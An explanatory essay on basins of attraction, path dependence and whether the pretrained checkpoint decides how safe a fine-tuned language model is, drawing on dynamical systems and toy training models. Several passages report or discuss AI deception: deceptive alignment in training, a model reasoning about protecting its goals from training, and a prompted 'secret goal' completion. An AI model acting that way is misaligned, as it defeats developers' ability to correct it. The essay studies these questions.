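# Basins of attraction in fine-tuning: does the pretrained checkpoint decide how safe the fine-tuned model is?

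## What a basin of attraction is and what fine-tuning starts from

A basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which a changing system ends up in the same place. The term comes from nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics of systems, such as pendulums and climates, in which effects are not proportional to causes. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model that has learned from general text and trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The idea of a basin makes more precise the practical question of whether the result would be about as safe if the developer had started from a different model of the same kind and done everything else identically.

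If the same fine-tuning makes all the candidate starting models equally safe, they lie in one basin as far as safety goes, and anyone who wants safe behaviour can concentrate on fine-tuning. If not, the earlier training settled part of the outcome before the safety work began. A team that starts from a different model could then follow a proven recipe exactly and still get a less safe model than the team that devised it.

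### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge collection of general writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning starts from one of these copies, the pretrained checkpoint. A model at this stage continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, because lists of questions also appear in the writing it learned from.

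Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict good answers to a collection of requests, with the same next-fragment objective as in pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a judge preferred one answer, and shifts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers also use these methods to train safety behaviours such as refusal, in which the model declines to help with a harmful request, for example one for instructions to build a weapon. A model's refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests on a fixed list that it declines.

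The loss in DPO, the number that training minimises, compares the model in training with a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood when DPO began. Many reinforcement learning set-ups likewise add a penalty for drifting away from such a copy. Changing the checkpoint therefore changes both where training starts and the function it minimises. Plain SFT has no such term, so with the same data its loss function is the same whatever the checkpoint. This makes SFT a cleaner test of whether the starting position matters.

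### Attractors, basins and boundaries

A dynamical system has a state, which is a list of numbers, and a rule that determines how the state changes. For a pendulum, the state is an angle and a speed, and the set of all possible pairs is its state space. In *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009) define an attractor as a set of states that meets four conditions. First, a system that starts in the set stays in it. Second, a system that starts anywhere in some open region around the set approaches it over time. Third, no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. Fourth, the set is stable, which means that a system that starts close enough to it stays close. The attractor's basin of attraction contains every starting state from which the system approaches the attractor. A state lies on the basin boundary when every neighbourhood of it, however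 small, contains states from more than one basin.

Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2024) explain in *Multistability and unpredictability* that the term "basin" comes from hydrology, where a river's basin is the land whose rain ends up in that river. The boundary between two basins is a watershed. Raindrops that fall a few inches apart on a ridge can reach different oceans, while raindrops that fall a hundred miles apart in the same valley end up in the same river.

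The smallest useful example has a single variable, x, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³.

The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and +1, so a system that starts at one of these values stays there. Between 0 and 1 the right-hand side is positive, so x grows towards 1. Above 1 it is negative, so x shrinks towards 1. Negative values of x move towards −1 in the same way. So +1 and −1 are attractors, the basin of +1 is all the positive numbers, the basin of −1 is all the negative numbers, and the boundary is the single point 0. Physicists call this system a double well because the curve x⁴/4 − x²/2 has two dips with a hump between them, and x moves like a ball rolling down that curve through thick syrup.

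Two runs of the system that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are 0.02 apart at first and 2 apart at the end, a hundred times farther. Two runs that start at 0.2 and 3 are 2.8 apart at first, but both end at 1. The end point is therefore extremely sensitive to the start near zero and almost unaffected by it in most other places. An experimenter who sampled starts only between 0.2 and 3 would report that the start makes no difference, while one who sampled only around zero would report that it makes all the difference. Their measurements would be correct for the starts they sampled but would reveal little about the system as a whole.

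Runs that start near the boundary also take longer to show where they will end up. From 0.2 the system takes about one unit of time to pass 0.5, and from 0.01 it takes about four. After one unit, the runs from 0.01 and −0.01 are still only about 0.05 apart, so anyone who stopped there might well conclude that they were headed for the same place.

### Fractal boundaries and final-state sensitivity

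In the double well, we can easily calculate how much a basin boundary limits prediction. Suppose we pick a start at random between −2 and 2 and can measure it only to within an error e. The outcome is uncertain if the start lies within e of the boundary at zero, which happens with probability e/2. The uncertain fraction is therefore proportional to the error: an error of 0.01 leaves 0.5% of starts uncertain, and an error of 0.001 leaves 0.05%.

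Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that nonlinear systems with several attractors commonly give much worse returns on precision. They defined an exponent a, now usually called the uncertainty exponent, by the relation

f(e) ∝ eᵃ, with a = D − d,

where f(e) is the share of starts whose outcome is uncertain at error e, D is the dimension of the state space and d is the dimension of the basin boundary. The second equation comes from counting boxes. Cover the boundary with small boxes of side e. A boundary of dimension d needs a number of boxes proportional to 1/eᵈ, each box has volume eᴰ, and so the uncertain region has a total volume proportional to eᴰ⁻ᵈ. Pelikan (1985), in *A dynamical meaning of fractal dimension*, gave a mathematical treatment of the link between sensitivity and dimension.

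For a smooth boundary, such as a point on a line or a curve in a plane, d is one less than D, and a is 1. But a boundary can also be a fractal, which has structure at every scale and usually a dimension that is not a whole number. Then d is larger than D − 1 and a is smaller than 1. For example, the middle-thirds Cantor set is made by cutting the middle third out of a line segment, then out of each remaining piece, and so on without end. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, each of length 1/3ⁿ, so at an error of 1/3ⁿ the uncertain share is about (2/3)ⁿ. This makes a equal to 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.369, the value that *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) gives for basins with this boundary. A tenfold improvement in measurement then cuts uncertainty by a factor of only 2.3, consistent with Daza and colleagues' rule of thumb that the gain for fractal basins is two- or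 threefold.

With lower exponents, extra precision helps even less. At a = 0.2, measuring the starting point ten times more precisely cuts uncertainty by a factor of only 1.6, and a tenfold cut requires 100,000 times the precision. Exponents this low occur in practice. For a pair of coupled model nerve cells, *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports that a tenfold cut in uncertainty requires an initial error nearly 400,000 (10⁵·⁶) times smaller.

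Such boundaries come from stretching and folding. Aguirre and colleagues illustrate this with a rectangle of starts between a left and a right attractor. One step of the rule stretches the rectangle and bends it into an S that partly sticks out on both sides. Of seven vertical stripes in the original rectangle, two leave to the left, two leave to the right, and three land back inside. The next step divides each of those three into seven thinner stripes in the same way, and repeating this produces ever finer stripes that belong alternately to the left and right basins. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems, though smooth ones occur too. The extreme case is a riddled basin, in which every start, not only those near an edge, has starts from another basin arbitrarily close to it.

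Measuring the exponent a takes many runs. The standard method is to run the system from a starting point and from points a distance e to either side, and to mark the starting point as uncertain if the runs do not all reach the same attractor. After this has been done for many starting points and many values of e, a is the slope of the logarithm of the uncertain share plotted against the logarithm of e. The runs take little compute for a simulated pendulum, but for a language model each one is a complete round of post-training. Comparing five or ten checkpoints is not enough to distinguish a smooth boundary from a fractal one, and may not reveal a boundary at all.

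Final-state sensitivity differs from chaos in the everyday sense of the butterfly effect. On a chaotic attractor, two nearby states move apart exponentially fast, yet both remain on the attractor and their long-run averages agree. Similarly, tiny details of today's weather affect tomorrow's without changing the climate. Sensitivity at a basin boundary concerns *which* attractor the system reaches, and it can occur even when the attractors themselves are not chaotic. Daza and colleagues describe a toy in which a rod with a magnet at its tip swings above three other magnets, marked yes, no and maybe. The rod always comes to rest over one of them, but which one can depend on tiny differences in how it starts.

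Two fine-tuning runs can diverge without ending up in different basins. Their weights might drift apart until the two models word every answer differently, and the models might still refuse the same requests. That divergence would be no evidence that the starting checkpoint affects safety.

### Training as a dynamical system

The state of a model in training is its full list of weights, θ, and the simplest training rule is gradient descent:

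θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

Here L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Each step moves the weights a little way downhill, so training repeatedly applies a map from weights to weights. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) defines the basin of a point θ* as the set of all initial weights from which repeated steps converge to θ*. This definition is slightly broader than usual because θ* can be any point where the gradient is zero, including a saddle, which is level but has a downhill way out.

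The double well becomes a training problem with one weight if we use its curve, x⁴/4 − x²/2, as the loss. Each update then changes the weight from x to x + η(x − x³), where η is the step size. If the weight starts at 3 and the step size is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and then climbs to +1, as in the continuous version. With a step size of 0.2, it overshoots to −1.8, then moves to −0.99 and settles at −1, in the other well. With a step size of 0.5, it goes to −9, then to 351, and never comes back. The loss and starting weight are the same in all three cases, so the loss curve alone is not enough to find a basin of attraction, which depends on the whole training procedure.

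Liang and Montúfar prove results of this kind for a slightly richer problem, in which gradient descent must find two vectors u and v whose product equals a given number. Many different pairs solve it equally well. If the step size is below a critical value, which depends on the start, training converges to a solution from almost every start. Near the critical value, it becomes hard to predict which solution training will reach. Arbitrarily close to a start on the boundary between convergence and divergence, some starts lead to solutions with arbitrarily large weights and others lead to a saddle. When they add the common penalty on large weights, this boundary becomes fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249. In a plane, that corresponds to an uncertainty exponent of about 0.75, which means that specifying the start ten times more precisely reduces the share of starts with an uncertain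 outcome by a factor of about 5.6.

Fractal boundaries arise in gradient descent, and Liang and Montúfar also find chaotic behaviour in deep networks trained on real data. But their result concerns step sizes close to the point where training breaks down, and they contrast it with stable dynamics at smaller ones. The theorem shows that extreme sensitivity to the checkpoint is possible in principle, but fine-tuning normally uses small step sizes, so there is little reason to expect it in ordinary post-training. Post-training also follows the simple map only loosely, because it draws a random batch of examples at each step and stops after a set number of steps whether or not the weights have settled.

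Identifying basins in fine-tuning requires deciding which final models count as the same outcome. No two post-training runs from different checkpoints finish with identical weights, and safety doesn't require them to. Daza and colleagues allow any characteristic that separates one long-run state from another to define the outcomes. Refusal is a natural candidate, since we can ask which checkpoints lead to models that refuse reliably. But sorting checkpoints by refusal rate doesn't by itself show that there are basins. If the final rate rose smoothly with some property of the checkpoint, a cut-off at 90 per cent would still divide the checkpoints into two groups, with no attractor in either. To show that there are two basins, an experiment must find that runs in the same group move closer together during training while runs in different groups move further apart.

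A basin's size also affects how often its outcome occurs, but this depends on where the starting points fall. Daza and colleagues give the example of a loaded die: if the basin of one face is 20 times as large as all the others combined, that face will come up nearly every time. This assumes that throws sample the state space evenly. Pretrained checkpoints don't sample weight space evenly, because pretraining has moved them into a tiny and very unusual part of it. A basin that fills almost all of weight space might contain none of them. A developer wants to know how the outcomes are spread over the checkpoints that pretraining produces.

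### Three meanings of "basin"

Neural network researchers use "basin" for two things other than a basin of attraction, and they often shift between the three meanings.

A *loss basin* is a region of low loss in which a straight line can join any two models without a rise in loss along the way. Such a rise is called a loss barrier. To test for one, researchers mix the weights of two finished models in various proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. The test requires no further training, and it measures safety only if the loss itself does. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur et al., 2020) generally found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. On language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that a pretrained model may favour a small set of basins rather than a single one.

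Two toy examples show that sharing a loss basin is neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to behave alike. First, let the loss be (uv − 1)², where u and v are weights and the model computes their product. The models (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) behave identically and both have zero loss. But the point halfway between them, (5.5, 0.55), has a product of about 3 and a loss of about 4, so the two models are in different loss basins. Second, let the loss be (w₁ − 1)², and let the model refuse harmful requests whenever another weight, w₂, is positive. All models with w₁ = 1 have zero loss and form a single loss basin. Training never changes w₂, so the checkpoint alone determines whether the fine-tuned model refuses. It refuses if the checkpoint has w₂ = 3, but not if the checkpoint has w₂ = −3. Something like this could happen whenever the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, because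 the loss then has no term that directly measures how the model responds to them.

A *safety basin* is a region of weights around an aligned model in which random perturbations hardly change its refusal rate. Experimenters find one by adding random noise to a finished model's weights and testing it on harmful requests. In the toy model with w₂ = 3, a random kick of size 1 leaves refusal intact, so the safety basin is wide. It is not a basin of attraction, however, because nothing returns w₂ to 3 after the kick. Further training may also push the weights in a particular direction, which random noise almost never does. In a model with a billion weights, a random kick of length 1 moves the weights only about 0.00003 along any one chosen direction, while a training step of the same length can go entirely in that direction. A model that still refuses after a lot of random noise may therefore stop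 refusing after a little fine-tuning.

Even where a true basin of attraction exists, perturbing the system from its attractor can give a very poor idea of the basin's extent. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with tentacles*, studied rings of identical oscillators, each coupled to its neighbours. Such a ring can settle into many different states, which differ in how many full cycles the phase completes around the ring. They randomly perturbed the ring from these states and recorded which perturbations it recovered from. For large rings, this test identified a core region that held almost none of the basin's volume. Most of the volume lay in long, thin tentacles that extend far across the state space, so a straight line that leaves a basin can re-enter it farther on. Earlier work on jammed packings of spheres had reported the same shape, as *The tentacles landscape* (2026) notes.

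Zhang and Strogatz expect their reasoning to hold for resting-point attractors in any high-dimensional system with a bounded, closed state space. Weight space is unbounded, so the argument does not carry over directly, and not all high-dimensional basins have tentacles. *Rare but stable* (2026) studies swarmalators, model particles that move and synchronise at the same time, and finds that their chance of returning to the original state falls to zero once a perturbation exceeds a certain size. Their basin is a compact core without tentacles. The paper's explanation is that oscillators that interact only with their neighbours can rearrange themselves locally and settle into a distant state, whereas every particle in the swarmalator model interacts with all the others. Perturbing a finished model cannot show which of these shapes, if either, a basin in weight space would have, so finding out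 requires training runs from starting points that are far apart.

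## Two opposing views: the checkpoint decides, or the fine-tuning does

Researchers mostly debate how much a model's starting point matters in terms of path dependence. Training is highly path-dependent if its result depends strongly on where it started and on chance events along the way, such as the order of the data. If path dependence is low, similar training runs produce much the same model whatever happened early on. The pretrained checkpoint is a point partway between random weights and the finished assistant, so people who expect high path dependence tend to expect it to have a lasting effect on the model's safety, while people who expect low path dependence tend to expect post-training to remove that effect.

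Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described these as two possible worlds in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, called both "still very live possibilities", and warned that they don't cover every case. Whether a model's early state predicts its late state is a separate question from whether different runs agree. For example, if all pretraining runs produced the same habits and post-training left them alone, a test of the checkpoint would perfectly predict the finished model's habits, but swapping checkpoints wouldn't change them.

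### Early features that shut out later ones

The argument for high path dependence is that training builds a network piece by piece, so what it learns early can affect what it learns later. A feature is a part of the network that detects or computes something useful, such as whether a request concerns weapons. Suppose that a network may learn either feature A or feature B first, that A makes feature C easier to learn and B makes feature D easier to learn, and that C and D exclude each other. Whether the network ends up with C or D then depends on which of A and B it happened to learn first. If C makes the model accept correction from its developers and D makes it only pretend to, that early accident has decided whether the model really accepts correction. In a network with low path dependence, learning A or B first would not block any other feature, so training would learn both in either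 order and produce the same model.

One feature can block another simply by doing its job. Gradient descent changes weights only where the change would lower the loss, so once a feature has brought the loss down, little is left to drive the growth of an alternative. Take a model with two grounds for refusing a request: that the request is harmful, with strength a, and that it contains an alarming word, with strength b. Every harmful request in the training data happens to contain an alarming word, and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². With small steps, training changes both strengths at the same rate,

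da/dt = db/dt = 1 − a − b,

so the difference a − b never changes. A checkpoint with a = 0.9 and b = 0 ends at a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. A checkpoint with a = 0 and b = 0.9 ends at a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. Both finished models have zero loss and refuse everything they should in the training data. But when a harmful request comes in polite language, only a counts, and the model with a = 0.05 complies.

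In this example, the starting checkpoint can matter a great deal even though there are no separate basins. Every pair with a + b = 1 is a possible end point, and a slightly different checkpoint gives a slightly different model.

### Kirk's argument from unfinished pretraining

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post Robert Kirk wrote after Meta released its LLaMA models in early 2023, gives a more specific reason to expect path dependence. The argument starts from linear mode connectivity, which two trained models have when they share a loss basin. Earlier work had found that connected image models use similar mechanisms, meaning that the same changes to the input leave their answers unaffected. Those models had been trained to convergence, the point at which further training barely lowers the loss. Connected fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early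 language model, also generalised in similar ways. Kirk reasoned that a procedure that always produces connected models is roughly path-independent.

The next step compares language models by length of pretraining. Fine-tuning runs of BERT on the same task often end up disconnected, while runs of RoBERTa do not. The main difference between the two models is that RoBERTa was pretrained for much longer and on more data. T5, also pretrained for a long time, resembled RoBERTa, although Kirk found that evidence weaker because the experimenters trained only one pair of models per experiment. Kirk also pointed to an OpenAI summarisation project, whose researchers trained three to ten copies of a scoring model with different seeds and got better results by keeping the best, so the copies must have differed. Their base model had probably not been trained to convergence either.

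The largest models of the time passed through their training data only once, because that was the most efficient use of computing power. They therefore stopped far from convergence, more like BERT than RoBERTa. Kirk concluded that supervised fine-tuning of such models would be path-dependent, meaning that different runs would produce models that work differently inside and behave differently in unfamiliar situations. The proposed mechanism is that a pretrained model has many features that would help with the new task, and many combinations of them fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Longer pretraining makes one combination stand out as the most predictive, so every run uses it.

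Kirk labelled the argument speculative and wrote it up in about two hours. It generalises from a few small models to much larger ones, and its premise about how developers train large models fits recent models poorly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists BLOOM-176B (2022) in its dataset *training tokens per parameter* at about 2 training tokens (fragments of text) per weight. Llama 3-70B (2024) had 214, and Kimi K2 (2025) had 484 for each weight it uses on any one token. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this ratio has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 among models whose weights anyone can download.

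Data per weight is only a rough guide to convergence, but Kirk relied on it too, suggesting that Chinchilla and LLaMA might fine-tune more consistently than GPT-3 and PaLM because they were trained on more data for their size. By the same reasoning, recent models should be even more consistent, which experiments on longer pretraining can test.

Even if fine-tuning now gives more consistent results, the checkpoint could still matter. Kirk's definition of path dependence covers data order and random initialisation, and the evidence mostly compares fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained model. If long pretraining makes one set of features stand out, which set stands out still depends on the pretraining. Two checkpoints could each give perfectly repeatable results, one safe and the other not. Kirk noted that fine-tuning may consistently follow a bad path, which developers would then be less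 able to change. The updated argument implies less variation between seeds and possibly a larger role for the checkpoint.

### Characters and goals from pretraining

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a different reason to think that pretraining shapes the result. To predict text by and about people, a model has to learn to simulate many characters, including forum users, politicians and fictional robots. On their account, post-training draws out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. They expect training to reuse the machinery for simulating characters because adapting it is simpler than building a new source of behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates.

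In one example, Marks and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, so it presumably came from the pretraining text. However, the prompt strongly steered the model toward a sinister secret, so the answer is better evidence of which characters were available to the model than of how it usually behaves.

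The starting point could also matter because the model protects it. A model that can work out how training will change it might give the answers that training rewards, so that training leaves its goals unchanged. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a post from the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons this way unprompted, apparently to protect goals it takes to be its developers' own. They warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning. If so, the goals a model protects may come from partway through post-training rather than from the pretrained checkpoint.

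### Later training that erases early differences

On the low path dependence view, runs may learn different features early on, but the differences don't last. Suppose some runs have learned feature C and others D, and then a more efficient feature E replaces C or D in every run. The runs look highly path-dependent until E appears, but then they all become alike, and any safety that came from C is lost.

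Hubinger's example is grokking, which researchers have seen in networks that learn arithmetic. Such a network learns what Hubinger calls "random stuff" for a long time before it converges on an exactly correct algorithm. What happens before then makes no difference to the algorithm. But arithmetic is a favourable case, because it has an exact solution that every run can reach. It's less clear that there is one best way to refuse a harmful request.

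Differences can also fade gradually, without any new feature. Take the model with two grounds for refusal again and add the usual small penalty on large weights. The equations become

da/dt = 1 − a − b − λa and db/dt = 1 − a − b − λb,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Subtracting one from the other shows that a − b now shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so every checkpoint eventually leads to the same model. But this can take a long time. If λ is 0.01, the difference halves every 69 units of time, while the error on the training data halves about every third of a unit. A developer who stopped after 5 units, when the loss had levelled off, would find 95% of the original difference still there. After 500 units, less than 1% would remain. The same training procedure is highly path-dependent for one developer and hardly at all for the other.

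Both strengths settle at about 0.5, so the shared end point isn't especially safe either. It is an improvement for the checkpoint that relied on alarming words but a loss for the one that had learned to recognise harm.

### The argument from volume

A more general argument for low path dependence concerns how much of weight space each function takes up. Many settings of the weights make a network compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. Suppose each weight can only be +1 or −1. About one network in a thousand will follow a simple rule that requires particular values for 10 weights, while about one in a billion will follow a complicated rule that requires particular values for 30. The simple rule is about a million times as common because it leaves more weights free. If training finds functions roughly in proportion to their share of weight space,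 it will nearly always find the simple rule, and the path it takes will hardly matter.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea in *Scheming AIs* (2023), but he is more convinced by another argument that training favours simplicity. An algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves the others free for work that earns the model more reward, so training should favour it for that reason alone.

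Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the volume argument on small networks. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kind with random batches. They counted two networks as the same function f if they gave the same labels to a set of test examples. For a function that fits the training data S perfectly, they defined

P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f, and P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. P_B is therefore the chance of ending up with f by drawing weights at random until some fit the data. They compared it with P_SGD(f|S), the share of training runs that end in f.

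For each estimate of P_SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random weights, on tasks with two possible answers, such as classifying images or film reviews. They estimated P_B with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The two probabilities agreed closely, even though P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude from one function to another. The remaining differences depended on settings such as the batch size. They concluded that a network's design, more than anything special about SGD, explains why trained networks do well on new examples.

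They reasonably describe P_SGD as a measure of the size of a function's basin of attraction, but it is an average over random starts, so it can hide how much each start matters. In the double well, if the "function" is the sign of x and the start is drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, random sampling and training each give a positive sign half the time. The two probabilities agree exactly, even though the start completely determines the outcome. Close agreement implies low path dependence only where one kind of function takes up nearly all the volume, and then only for random starts like those in the experiment, not for pretrained checkpoints.

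*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) also challenges the argument in its own setting. It compares small image classifiers found by random guessing with others trained by SGD, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. The guessed networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. The trained networks averaged 83.6% with starting weights drawn from a wide range used in an earlier study, and 96.3% with starting weights of a more suitable scale. With the wide range, the loss became tiny as soon as a network classified every training image correctly, so training nearly stopped.

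Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change how these networks classify anything. Yet SGD produced clearly different results from starting networks that differed only in scale. This is a small example of training results depending on the starting weights, and comparing the networks' answers before training would not have revealed it.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that studies of this question disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They worked with networks whose weights were all +1 or −1 and estimated how many of the settings that fit the training data reach each level of accuracy on new images. For their basic network on handwritten digits, SGD was more accurate than the typical setting that fit the data, by 27.4 percentage points with 30 training examples and by 6.7 with 600.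 SGD's advantage shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, but the basic network's advantage on images of clothing rose slightly between 300 and 600 examples, from 7.3 points to 8.4. Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks, with at most about 152,000 weights, are not models of large-scale training. If the pattern carries over to post-training, the path training takes should matter less the more thoroughly the data cover a behaviour.

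### How much post-training it takes to outweigh the prior

The simplest argument for low path dependence is that enough post-training will outweigh the checkpoint's initial tendencies. A base model, which has only been pretrained, already has some tendency to behave well or badly when asked to act as an assistant, which researchers call its alignment prior. "Prior" is a term from Bayesian statistics, and Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of their theory in which fine-tuning works much like Bayesian updating. The base model starts with a range of hypotheses about the Assistant's character, and each training example gives more weight to the characters most likely to have written it.

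Suppose there are only two candidate characters, one harmless and one malicious. One checkpoint starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the harmless character, and another with odds of 10 to 1 against. The harmless character is twice as likely as the malicious one to produce each training example, so each example doubles the odds. After ten examples, the odds are 10,240 to 1 for the first checkpoint and about 102 to 1 for the second. The probability of the harmless character has risen from 91% for the first and 9% for the second to above 99% for both.

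If the malicious character would have given exactly the same answers, the examples don't change the odds, and the checkpoints stay at 91% and 9% however long training lasts. Hubinger's talk is about such a case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to get through it and can't be distinguished by its behaviour there from a model that means well. Under the same rule of updating, post-training therefore determines whatever its data can distinguish, and the checkpoint determines the rest.

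Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Post-training can probably teach some behaviour from scratch, and they expect that a massive increase in post-training would make finished models less like their base models. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025, but that they did not notice their theory becoming worse at predicting behaviour.

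OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) makes the strongest case for the opposite view. The researchers tried to change a model's alignment prior by adding a stage of training between pretraining and post-training. They concluded that later reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the added stage did in situations unlike the added data. They left open whether a change made during pretraining would last longer. Their post-training included no safety training, so the result concerns the effect of learning mathematics, coding and similar skills.

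### What a developer should do on each view

A developer who expects high path dependence should intervene early. The developer could change the pretraining data, for example by adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably, as Marks and colleagues recommend. The developer could also compare several checkpoints before committing to one. If path dependence is high, safety tests partway through training are valuable because their results will probably still hold at the end, when the model may have become too capable for the tests to be reliable. But results would also be harder to reproduce, because a second laboratory would have to copy the first one's whole procedure, including details that nobody knew were important.

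If path dependence is low, small differences between laboratories matter little, and effort is better spent on the data and objectives of post-training. But a reassuring test result halfway through training may be a poor guide to the final model, because later training can replace whatever produced that result. Later training would also undo a small early correction.

Low path dependence also creates a problem for developers who plan to fine-tune several models, inspect their internals and keep only the safe ones. As Kirk points out, this plan works only if the models differ. When every run gives the same result, the models all pass or all fail, and a developer whose models all fail has to change the training itself.

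### Where the views differ on facts

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly identical post-training closes the gap between checkpoints that differ in safety. If path dependence is low, the gap should close within a training run of ordinary length, whereas most of it should remain if path dependence is high. A single measurement at the end can't distinguish a gap that is closing slowly from one that has stopped closing, so experimenters need to measure it at several points during training.

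They also need to test behaviour that the post-training data don't cover. Checkpoints that come to respond alike to familiar harmful requests may still respond differently to requests in another style, as in the example with alarming words. Both views predict similar responses to familiar requests, so telling the views apart requires testing unfamiliar ones and examining the network's internals to see whether features from pretraining have survived or been replaced.

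Finally, the views differ on what happens if an experimenter pushes a model's weights or behaviour off course partway through training and then continues as before. If all runs lead to the same outcome, training should undo the push, whatever its size. If there are several attractors, training should undo small pushes, but a large enough push should send the model permanently to a different outcome. If training preserves differences, as it does for the two grounds of refusal without the penalty, even a small push should leave a small, lasting change.

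## A third view: training is not the kind of system that has basins

The two opposing views disagree about whether different checkpoints lead to one outcome or several. On a third view, the checkpoint can affect the outcome by degrees, and no boundary in weight space separates safe starting points from unsafe ones. The argument for this view depends on how training differs from a textbook dynamical system, so it helps to begin with what training and such systems have in common.

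### Where training behaves like a textbook system

As the steps of gradient descent become very small, it turns into gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously downhill:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −|∇L|².

The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient, so it keeps falling until the gradient is zero. The weights can't cycle, because returning to an earlier point would mean returning to a higher loss. Chaotic attractors are also impossible, because a run on one would keep returning very close to states it had already visited, and a steadily falling loss prevents that.

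The gradient is also zero at a saddle, so a run could stop there instead of at a minimum. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that a random start has zero probability of leading to a given saddle, provided that the steps are small enough and the saddle has a direction that curves downwards. One of their examples is the loss x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which is the double well with a second weight added. It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at (0, 0). Only starts on the line y = 0 lead to the saddle, and a line has no area. This line is also the boundary between the basins of the two minima. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to saddles that are not isolated points.

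Lee and colleagues' limit on the step size also makes each update one-to-one, so it never sends two different settings of the weights to the same point. Liang and Montúfar trace their fractal boundaries to updates that fold weight space over itself several times, which a one-to-one update can't do. So with small steps and separate minima, training has basins, and they can be as simple as those of the double well.

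### Valleys instead of pits

The minima of a neural network often form continuous sets rather than separate points. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that when a network has more weights (n) than training examples (d), its lowest points usually form a set of dimension n − d. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, that is 900 dimensions. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) finds a connected set of minima in any network of the type it studies that has more neurons than the task needs, although it mentions an earlier example, with a small data set, where some minima are isolated.

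The smallest case has two weights. Let the model multiply its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and add the results, and let the only training example be the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. The loss is

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. This is the same loss as in the example of two grounds for refusal, so training again moves both weights at the same rate and preserves the difference between them. From (0, 0) it ends at (0.5, 0.5), and from (1, −1) it ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both models answer the training example perfectly. On the input (1, −1), which neither has seen, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2.

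These two runs have identical loss curves because the sum of the weights starts at 0 in both and grows at the same rate.

In general, if training starts with w₁ − w₂ = d, it ends at ((1 + d)/2, (1 − d)/2), and the trained model outputs d on the unseen input. Changing d by 0.01 changes that output by 0.01, wherever training starts. Two runs that started close together inside an ordinary basin would converge, while two that started close together on opposite sides of a boundary would move apart.

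The whole line of minima is an attractor, and its basin is the entire plane, so all starts lie in one basin. No single point on the line is an attractor, because each point attracts only the starts on the perpendicular line through it, which contains no open region of the plane. Starts in the same basin can therefore end as different models, so proving that two checkpoints share a basin of attraction would not show that fine-tuning makes them equally safe.

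### How long the start matters

Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, makes the difference fade, as it did with the two grounds for refusal. If its strength is λ, the gap between the two models' outputs on the unseen input shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so the starting point matters after a short run but not after a very long one. Both runs now converge to the same point, w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), which is an attractor in the full textbook sense.

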